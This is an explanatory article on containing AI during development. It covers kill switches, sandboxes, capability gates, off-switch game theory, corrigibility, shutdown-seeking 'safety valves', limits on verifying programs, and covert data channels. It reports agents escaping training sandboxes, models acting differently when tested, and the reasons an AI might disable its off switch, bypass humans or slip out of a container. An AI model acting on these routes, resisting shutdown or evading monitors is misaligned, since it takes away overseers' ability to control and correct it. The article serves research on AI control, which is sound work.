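# Containing an AI during development: off switches, sandboxes, controlled access and capability gates

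## What containing a developing AI means

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, containment means using controls outside an AI system to limit what it can affect, whatever its goals are. For a long time, containment was a subject for thought experiments about machines that nobody could build. It became an engineering problem in 2026, when agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still training or testing reached the internet from environments that should have contained them. The same year, American lawmakers began to call for ways to switch such systems off.

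Developers and theorists have proposed four kinds of external safeguard for an AI during development. An off switch, or kill switch, is any means by which people outside the AI can stop it running. A container, or sandbox, is a computing environment meant to stop a program inside it from reaching anything outside except through permitted channels. Controlled access is a set of rules on which people, tools, networks and data may reach the AI. A capability gate is a rule that training, internal use or release may proceed only after the system has passed stated tests and the developer has put stated safeguards in place. People who agree on whether these measures can hold a capable system may well disagree on whether a company can afford them and still get useful work out of the system.

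### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) begins as a very large collection of random numbers. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In the first stage of training, the developer's computers feed the model text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust every weight slightly to improve its predictions. After trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program.

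The next stage is post-training. Its most consequential form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a grading program scores the attempts, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, also happens mostly at this stage. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

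Post-training now often involves tools. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop: the model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. This matters for containment because a model learning to work this way acts on real computers before its development is finished.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's weights at that moment. The finished weights are also a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which would take nearly four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. To run the model, servers load the file onto specialized chips. Anyone with the file and enough of these chips can run thousands of copies at once.

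An AI's weights are usually on servers with AI chips, while the commands that an agent writes run in a sandbox on another computer. Reports of an AI "escaping" usually mean that an agent's commands reached something outside the sandbox. The weights stayed where they were, and the developer could still end the process that was producing the commands. If the weights leave, a copy can run on hardware that the developer does not control, and the developer cannot switch it off. Developers therefore need off switches at several levels, from a single agent or training job up to the power supply of a data center. They also need to isolate the environment where the commands run and secure the weights, including every old checkpoint.

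### What a system can do and what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field much of its vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided the ways of controlling a machine smarter than people into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Research on motivation selection is now mostly called alignment.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) lists four methods in each of Bostrom's two families. On the capability side, boxing contains the system physically or limits its information channels, and stunting runs it on inferior hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Incentive methods make it depend on a reward that people control. On the motivation side, designers might program ethical principles into the system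 directly, teach it to stay within constraints, give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules, or add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain.

Containment is narrower than Bostrom's capability control, which also includes incentive methods. Those methods fall outside the definition of containment because they depend on the system's goals. A reward, for example, restrains only a system that wants it. The off switch is a borderline case. It is external, but a capable system might disable it, and whether the system would try depends partly on its goals. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of when a machine has reason to let people switch it off.

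### The four safeguards in practice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The research stage also includes an off switch. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *OpenAI Announces Three-Stage Safeguards for AI in Development* (2026) that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

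Politicians tend to imagine a more sweeping kill switch. In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Scribner (2026) reports that President Donald Trump had hinted at such technology, saying we "always have something to stop them". In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have yet to settle who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified. An order to "switch off the AI" could mean stopping one training job or shutting down a product that millions of people are using.

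One example of a container is the environment that OpenAI described in October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company built what it calls an offline world for training and testing, isolated it with several layers of defense, and had its own strongest models look for holes. Layers can be nested containers, so that a program that leaves the inner one is still inside the outer one. An offline container takes more work than it might seem, because an agent learning to write software needs documentation, code libraries and websites to practice on, and somebody has to supply copies or imitations of them.

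Controlled access covers both what the AI may reach and who may reach the AI. A rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights would guard against people, while OpenAI's decision to end internet access for frontier models during training restricts the models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) traced that decision to a series of incidents. In this case, the container enforces the rule against connecting to the internet.

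In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a capability gate that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes these documents will develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Some gates apply only above a capability threshold, a stated level of ability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It also named a second warning, a security incident during a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

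The safeguards depend on one another. A capability gate can open only on the evidence of tests, and tests on a system of unknown ability are best run in a container. Containers can fail, and then people need the off switch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. That time is not directly comparable with the 35 seconds, which are counted from the order to stop. In an emergency, somebody must first notice that something is wrong. An automatic halt removes the wait for a person, provided that the monitor detects the breach.

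### Why development is a special case

A released model's weights stay fixed until the next update, but a model in training keeps changing. A few days after developers test a checkpoint, reinforcement learning may have added skills or habits that nobody has looked for. Developers can forecast roughly how much a larger training run will improve a model, but they are much worse at forecasting which particular abilities will appear. They therefore have to choose how strong the containment should be before they know what the model will be able to do.

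OpenAI also notes that models in development, unlike the released models that customers use, may not have finished safety and alignment training. Sometimes testers deliberately remove safeguards. If a model refuses to write attack software, evaluators learn little about how well it could do so, so to measure hacking ability they may switch off the refusals, supply tools and push the model to do its best. During such a test, safety depends mostly on the container and the off switch.

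Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This casts doubt on what the test measures, and a model could pass any capability gate because of behavior it shows only during testing.

### From sealed hardware to oracles

In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge dismissed confinement as impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given years, he argued, the prisoner would come up with a useful suggestion that would also set them free.

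In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), an AI theorist at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He expected a hostile superhuman machine to be a total loss for humanity even if its keepers locked it in a basement with only a text terminal. He proposed designing AI with benevolent goals instead. But the same work describes a concrete external safeguard for primitive programs that improve themselves, which resembles an early sketch of a tripwire combined with a capability gate.

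A counter tracks each improvement the program makes to itself. If the program averages 1,000 improvements a day, then reaching 50,000 within 24 hours will page the programmers and trigger a save-and-shutdown. The check runs at each improvement because a fast machine could improve itself a lot in an hour. In a more general version, the counter tracks only improvements that no programmer has validated. Work can then continue at full speed while programmers are watching, but it slows if too many changes accumulate while they are on vacation. Yudkowsky himself noted that the counter would miss a leap in the quality of improvements, or a program that becomes generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements.

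In 2002 Yudkowsky presented the argument over sealed hardware as a dialogue. One speaker proposes a machine whose only communication channel is to its original programmers. The other answers that a superhuman mind would make them want to let it out, however good the box, because humans "are not secure". Yudkowsky tested the claim in a role-playing contest called the AI-box game.

The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more hopeful. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of a talk that year, Chalmers considered simulated worlds both the most plausible route to superhuman AI and the safest. Artificial minds would evolve in a virtual world with no "red pills" (a reference to the film *The Matrix*), meaning that nothing they did there could lead them out.

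A year later, Chalmers had grown doubtful. He reasoned that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless, because people must observe it to gain anything from it, and observing it lets information out. A system that understood human psychology well enough could use that understanding to get itself released. The designers would therefore also have to keep knowledge of humans from leaking in, and even the design of the world might reveal something about them. (Today's frontier models fail this condition from the start of training, because they learn from human writing.) Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but he still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when people could study a system before giving it any power. He also worried that if the inhabitants were conscious, ending the simulation would be a form of genocide, so he suggested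 slowing its clock instead.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a narrower design, the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged it safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, because people act on its answers and those answers can manipulate them. Bostrom's book then treated boxes and oracles as part of the wider problem of controlling AI, and insisted that developers would need their controls in place before a system became superintelligent. According to John Danaher's summary of the book for the IEET, a technology think tank, a system that had already become superintelligent might have a decisive advantage over human beings and be impossible to constrain.

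### The main positions

The dispute is far from settled. In the post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to judge between the sides.

Some developers hold that containment can work if they build it in layers. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes this approach as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring to limit the damage from any single failure. If three independent barriers each stop nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. But if the barriers share a flaw, or an attacker learns from each failure, they are no longer independent and many more attempts get through.

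Others value containment mainly as a way to gain time. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires only delay a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer will eventually build one without them. On this view, the delay is worthwhile if researchers use it to solve alignment.

More pessimistic writers expect containment to fail against any system much smarter than the people containing it. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore doubt that a box would hold a human-level or stronger AI for long. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of computation.

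Someone could also think that secure containment is feasible but that no developer will accept its commercial disadvantages. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make the economic half of this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that burying the computers under a dozen meters of concrete would work, but that such an AI is "safe, but useless", and that a company that confined its models tightly would lose to a more reckless rival. They doubt the feasibility half, because they think a box would fail once people put its contents to use. OpenAI's move to offline training is some evidence against their economic argument, since a leading company did accept the drawbacks of confinement. However, it acted after a series of incidents, and the change applies to research, while the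 products it sells remain connected.

The remaining position is that containment is unnecessary because machines have no drive to resist. Supporters argue that evolution gave animals a fear of death, and nobody has given one to software. Yudkowsky supported part of this argument in 2001, when he called selfishness an evolved trait and human-style political rebellion by AIs an absurdity, but he never inferred that AIs would be safe by default. The usual reply is that resistance requires no instinct, because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if it is switched off, and that alone is a reason to stay on. Containment is also useful when the system doesn't object to it, because an agent may come across a way out while only trying to finish its task.

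## Formal arguments about off switches and containers

### Why a machine might guard its switch

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later summarized the argument with the example of a robot on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a longer passage in which Russell applies the same point to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

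Suppose that a robot gets 10 points for delivering coffee, that there is a 5 percent chance somebody will switch it off on the way, and that it would lose 0.1 points by disabling the switch. It can expect 9.5 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9.9 if it disables it, so a machine that maximizes expected points will disable the switch. This holds only if the robot knows about the switch, can reach it and would lose less than half a point by tampering with it. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is easy to shut down because it almost certainly neither knows that people could stop it nor has any way to prevent them.

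The result also depends on the machine's goal, and Russell claimed it only for "more or less" any definite objective. Exceptions include a machine whose task ends before anyone could reach the switch and a machine whose goal is to be off. But a goal can lead to self-preservation even when survival isn't part of it. Conitzer cites an experiment in which game-playing agents learned out of curiosity, with no penalty for dying. They still avoided death because it sent them back to the start of the game, which had become too familiar.

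Training also affects whether a learner disables its off switch. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests an idea of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in a small simulated world. A learner, the "child", can disable its supervisor, the "mother", and then collect its own reward without interruption. Leaving her on gives the child more reward only if the reward for care is at least about 82 percent of the child's own reward. When the child's own reward was high, all five runs in each group that had trained with stop commands often switched the mother off. In the groups that had trained with corrections, the probability of switching her off rounded to zero. Five runs per group in a toy world are thin evidence about real systems, but they show that some reward-seeking learners will disable their off switch and others will not.

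Most of the formal work is about which goals and beliefs would give an AI a reason to resist shutdown, and whether designers can choose ones that don't. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's language models resist shutdown.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the dispute into a decision problem with two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering a single action, which would be worth U to the human. It aims to do what is best for the human, who knows U, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for U's possible values. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

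Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U weighted by their probabilities. If the robot defers, a rational human permits the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The outcome is then the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is at least as good as acting at once or the robot switching itself off. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

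Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to U = +10 and 0.2 to U = −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human will block the action in the bad case. The working switch is worth 4 points to the robot, so the robot has a reason to protect it.

All of this value comes from the link between the human's decision and U. If the switch let the action through at random with probability p, deferring would be worth 4p, which never exceeds the 4 points from acting. Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a random switch. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which exceeds 4 only if e is below 1/3. A robot that expects a higher error rate will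 bypass the switch because it believes that is better for the human.

The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. The payoffs below stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability of the bad case changes.

| Probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational human | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
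| 20% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | any error at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the last row holds in general. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They accept that a robot sometimes should not defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also derived a formula for the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. The incentive equals the variance of that belief times a measure of how closely the human's choices track U, minus the size of the robot's average estimate times the probability that the human will overrule its best guess.

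The first formal treatment of the off switch already contained a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A robot that is unsure of everything defers readily but cannot pick out actions worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and this loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

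### What the game assumes

The game has one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. If the robot can learn about U in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A related difficulty is that in a repeated game, the robot learns about human preferences each time the human answers, and once it has learned enough, it moves down the table toward the row where the incentive is zero.

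In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) objects to the kind of agent the theorem describes. Deferring is a way of learning, and the proof relies on the principle that free information never hurts. That principle holds for an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reasonably turn down information that could mislead it. Revising probabilities exactly is also intractable for large problems, so no physical machine should be certain that it will always do so.

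Neth's other objection is that signals go wrong. An assistant might think a hotel booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is then worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the difference is only 0.5, asking becomes the worse choice once the assistant mishears slightly more than 1 answer in 100. Asking also takes the human's time and attention. In the example with +10 and −20, the assistant no longer has a reason to defer if that loss is more than 4 points.

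The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes bypass the switch. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its deletion code fits. The four combinations are equally likely:

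| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human cannot tell which version of the code it is proposing to run. The human does best by refusing on the old system and accepting on the new one, which yields an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. In the best joint plan, the AI bypasses the human and runs old-version code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly. It asks only about new-version code, which can crash an old system. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

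Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which the obvious remedies, telling the human more or letting the human and the AI exchange a limited number of messages, make the AI defer less. A best plan in which the AI always defers is guaranteed only when the AI can report everything it has observed. That condition is hard to meet for agents that read and write far more than a supervisor can follow.

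Other work has refined the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) has "Nature" draw U at random before the robot moves, a standard device for games with hidden information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the exchange as signalling. Both keep the premise that the machine maximizes a utility function, and Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to this. The game is best read as a conditional claim that a machine will protect its off switch for its own reasons if it is unsure what people want, trusts their judgment and shares their aims.

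### Indifference and interruptible learning

An older idea was to make the agent indifferent to being switched off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the shutdown problem of how to modify a goal so that an agent lets people switch it off but otherwise behaves as before. They called agents that accept this kind of correction "corrigible". Their method gives the agent points for shutdown to make up for those it loses by stopping. If finishing a task is worth 100 points and shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains 100 points by blocking the switch. If the designers also award 100 points for shutdown, it gains nothing by blocking.

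The agent also gains nothing by keeping the switch in order. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 1 point, the agent leaves it loose, because a repaired switch adds nothing to the score. If the wire is in its way and cutting it would save a point, the agent cuts it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach can at best make an agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The robot in their game has a positive reason to preserve the switch, at least while it remains uncertain.

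In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a different danger, that repeated interruptions could distort what a system learns. For example, operators might often stop a warehouse robot near the loading dock to keep it away from trucks. If the robot uses reinforcement learning, it might learn that the dock is a bad place to earn reward, or that it should avoid the operators. Orseau and Armstrong called a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort the behavior it finally learns in this way.

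Whether this works depends on how the system learns. An off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, estimates the value of a step by assuming that the best available action will follow, so being forced to stop doesn't change its estimate. An on-policy learner, such as Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows. Forced stops therefore affect its estimates, and Orseau and Armstrong had to modify Sarsa. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of the main result, off-policy methods still learn the best policy for their reward, as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions are not too frequent.

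The theorem covers what a learner learns from being interrupted, but not a system that already understands what the switch does and plans around it. A learner that acts as if interruptions did not exist also has no more reason to maintain its switch than the indifferent agent has.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for an agent with a shutdown button: it must shut down when somebody presses the button, it must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. A program that does nothing satisfies the first two, so the difficulty is adding competence. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

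Suppose the compensation scheme pays the agent a fixed 100 points for being shut down. If a setback cuts the expected value of its task to 60, the agent gains 40 points by getting somebody to press the button. If its prospects improve to 140, it gains 40 by preventing anyone from pressing it. To keep the agent neutral about shutdown, the designers would have to match the payment to the agent's own forecast of the task's value at every moment, because a small error in either direction gives a capable agent a motive to cause or prevent shutdown.

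### A safety valve between two containers

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes to use that motive by making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI sits inside two nested containers, a deliberately weak inner one and an outer one that is as strong as possible, with a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button between them. If the AI cannot escape the inner container, it cannot reach the button, so it does the work people give it. If it is capable enough to escape, it will press the button and shut down before it has to deal with the outer container.

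The inner container must therefore have a way out for every ability that would worry its builders. Conitzer suggests a public web page that opens the inner container, or shuts the AI down, as soon as anyone visits it. The developers would tell the AI about the page, so if it gained unrestricted access to the web, or learned to talk a person into clicking a link, it could immediately use that ability to achieve its primary goal. He proposes puzzles about what other minds know and believe as the way out for an AI that can manipulate people. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the AI's operators, so that the AI solves them first.

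Earlier researchers had also studied AI that seeks its own shutdown, and some had suggested granting shutdown as a reward for completed work. The idea is attractive because such a system has a reason to set off a tripwire, whereas a system that seeks to keep running has a reason to hide its abilities from it.

Conitzer raises most of the objections himself. Several are problems of aligning the AI's goal, which containment was supposed to make less urgent. An AI whose main goal is to be off might take drastic measures to stay off, such as creating other AIs to make sure nobody restarts it. It might also delay shutting down while it arranges the world to favor its plan. An AI whose goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to shut down may find a destructive way that avoids the button. A model that has learned in training to complete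 every objective it receives might postpone the shutdown until it has finished the secondary task as thoroughly as possible.

The AI also has a channel through which it does its work. If it can use text to persuade people to act for it while it remains inside the inner container, then that container is too strong by Conitzer's own standard, and its builders have overlooked an ability. He doubts that builders will get all such judgments right. He also expects the AI to waste some effort on attempts to escape, though he thinks designers can limit this. Another risk is that society might come to rely on a system that fails to shut itself down for years and then succeeds. To avoid this, he recommends exits that an AI either finds at once or never finds.

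The remaining objections are about the developers. When a valuable system shuts itself down, its owners will be tempted to close the exit it used and restart it. If they keep doing this, the inner container gets stronger, and the valve no longer opens at the level it was designed for.

An informal theorem in the paper restates these worries as four assumptions. First, for every dangerous combination of abilities, a lower combination is enough to leave the inner container. Second, developers will test an AI whose abilities lie between the two before they try anything stronger. Third, that AI will immediately leave the inner container and press the button. Fourth, the developers will then stop building stronger systems. If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI.

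The proof takes only a few lines because almost all of the conclusion is built into the assumptions, which Conitzer calls strong. The second excludes sudden jumps in ability, and the fourth is a capability gate that the developers would have to keep to under commercial pressure. The containers provide a clear signal that it is time to stop. Conitzer claims more modestly that the valve can be added to other safety methods as a failsafe, and might catch a dangerous system by luck even if its builders had missed some of the dangers.

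### Why no program can screen every program

All these proposals depend on the machine's goals. The computability argument concerns a safeguard that does not depend on them, a program that checks any other program and lets it run only if it will do no harm. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* argues that nobody can build a checker that is always right. The proof uses a result from Alan Turing's work in 1936.

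Turing considered the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a predictor were always correct, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. If the prediction is that the program will stop, it runs forever, and if the prediction is that it will run forever, it stops. The predictor is wrong either way, so no perfect predictor can exist. A predictor can still be right about many individual programs.

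The argument about harm is a reduction, which means it shows that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that there is a checker that always finishes and correctly reports whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then carries out an explicitly harmful operation.
3. The new program does harm if T stops. If T runs forever, the harmful operation never comes.
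4. Ask the checker about the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops, which no program can determine in every case. The assumption in step 1 is therefore false.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a question that was still open when he wrote in November. Anyone can understand the code, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

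*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* extends its argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program's input. The paper also defines containment unusually strictly, requiring a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A sealed box that lets nothing out would fail this test because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect method for judging whether programs are harmful, but it does not show that every physical or digital barrier can be breached.

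### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research center on existential risk at Cambridge, argues that developers need a verdict only on the system they are building, not on every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers have verified particular operating systems.

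One of the original paper's examples now supports its critics. The paper used busy beavers to show how hard prediction is. These are tiny programs that run as long as possible, or write as many symbols as possible, before stopping. About 40 programs with five internal states were still unsolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, with a proof checked by computer. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger machines need new arguments, but the result shows that a fixed set of hard cases can be solved with enough work.

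CSER also suggests building an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under them. The restriction is awkward for today's agents because writing and running new programs is a large part of their job. It is easier to limit how long those programs may run.

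Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, develop this idea. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle a checker could try them all. This is impractical because even a 300-bit input, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter that inspects each output as it appears and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee depends on the filter's definition of harm, which they take as given.

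An agent runs in a loop that may never end, so it isn't guaranteed to stop. A counter that forces a stop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. This is the simplest kind of off switch, and it also means that a computer can, in principle, answer questions about the agent's behavior up to the point where it stops.

Checking a system may take as long as running it. Pérez-Acle proved that if a program may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on at least one program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any early verdict is wrong. For a finite computer with m bits of memory, the worst case takes on the order of 2^m steps. He also tested eight checkers, each on a program written to defeat it. The one that simulated the whole run was right every time, and the other seven failed at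 every time limit.

This result supports using containers. If perfect screening in advance takes as much computation as running the program, developers may as well run it inside a container and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. They then learn what the program does within the time limit without having to predict it.

A certificate of that kind covers only the limit it was issued for. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) bases a pessimistic argument on this, reasoning that a check over a bounded domain does not generalize and a check over an unbounded one runs into undecidability. This is correct within the paper's terms, but an operator who renews permission for one bounded period at a time never needs a certificate for all time. The operator does need the system to be as containable in the next period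 as it was in the last, which may not be true if the system has sent out a copy of itself or left instructions for a later run.

In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found only 1.6 percent unsafe. A test that watched the first 8 steps missed none of the shortest unsafe programs but about 30 percent of the longest. A test of 128 steps missed none. But random programs are not designed to outlast a test, and an AI that knows a test lasts 128 steps can write a program that waits until step 129 to do anything unsafe. The mathematics therefore matters mainly when a system is scheming rather than careless, which is the case containment exists for.

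A container can also reject anything it cannot verify as safe. The theorem allows this, since it rules out only a checker that admits every safe program and no harmful one. Pérez-Acle describes the achievable version as a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. Engineers already use this approach in operating systems, where the component that screens small extensions to the system's core rejects any it cannot prove safe.

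Rules that admit only safe programs also exclude some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how many for the crudest possible rule, which admits only programs that do not contain the forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe miniature programs with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. For a rule against leaking a secret, which admitted only programs that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 percent. Better rules would admit more, but any sound set of rules fails to cover some safe program of about the same length as the rules. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that above some level of complexity any fixed verifier fails to certify systems that do comply.

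Both papers suggest reducing the loss by making the program's author supply the evidence. A program can come with a proof that it is safe, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This moves the harder work to the AI, which may be good at it, and keeps the gatekeeper small and simple. Rules can also help if they require something visible, such as calling an audit function before writing to a disk. No finite record can show that a program will never misuse the disk, but a record can show whether the program made that call.

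A rule that a program's output must not depend on a secret is harder to check than a ban on a specific operation. Watching a program long enough will expose every violation of such a ban, but Pérez-Acle proved that no procedure can confirm every case of compliance with the secrecy rule, and none can confirm every leak. The theorems also simplify harm by treating it as a single operation that a monitor could recognize. An attempt to connect to the internet fits that description, but an oracle's manipulative answers do not.

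## Engineering designs for containers and controlled access

### The confinement problem

Programmers had to deal with untrustworthy programs long before there were capable AIs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. He assumed that the computer could stop the program from reading anything the customer had not given it. The remaining danger was that the program would pass the customer's data to its owner. Unlike wrong answers, such leaks usually leave no evidence.

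Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other memory that the program can write and someone else can read later. Legitimate channels are messages the program has to send, such as a bill for its services, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are side effects not designed for communication. For instance, a program that alternates between heavy and light computing slows the machine in a pattern that another program can measure and decode. Even if the effect is tiny, a suitable code will still transmit the message, but more slowly.

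A program that may not call any other program cannot leak, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. The alternative was to list the channels and block each one, although he doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. To block a covert channel, the operating system would slow the program down or add spurious activity until its visible behavior matched what the customer had specified. Because this could be very inefficient, Lampson mentioned a more efficient option for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much information the channel can carry. Steven Lipner agreed about the inefficiency in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels takes few resources, while closing covert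 channels causes an unreasonable loss of performance.

Designers of AI security have since returned to the cheaper option of capping how fast data can leave the building, which is now the main physical protection proposed for a model's weights.

### What an AI container has to do

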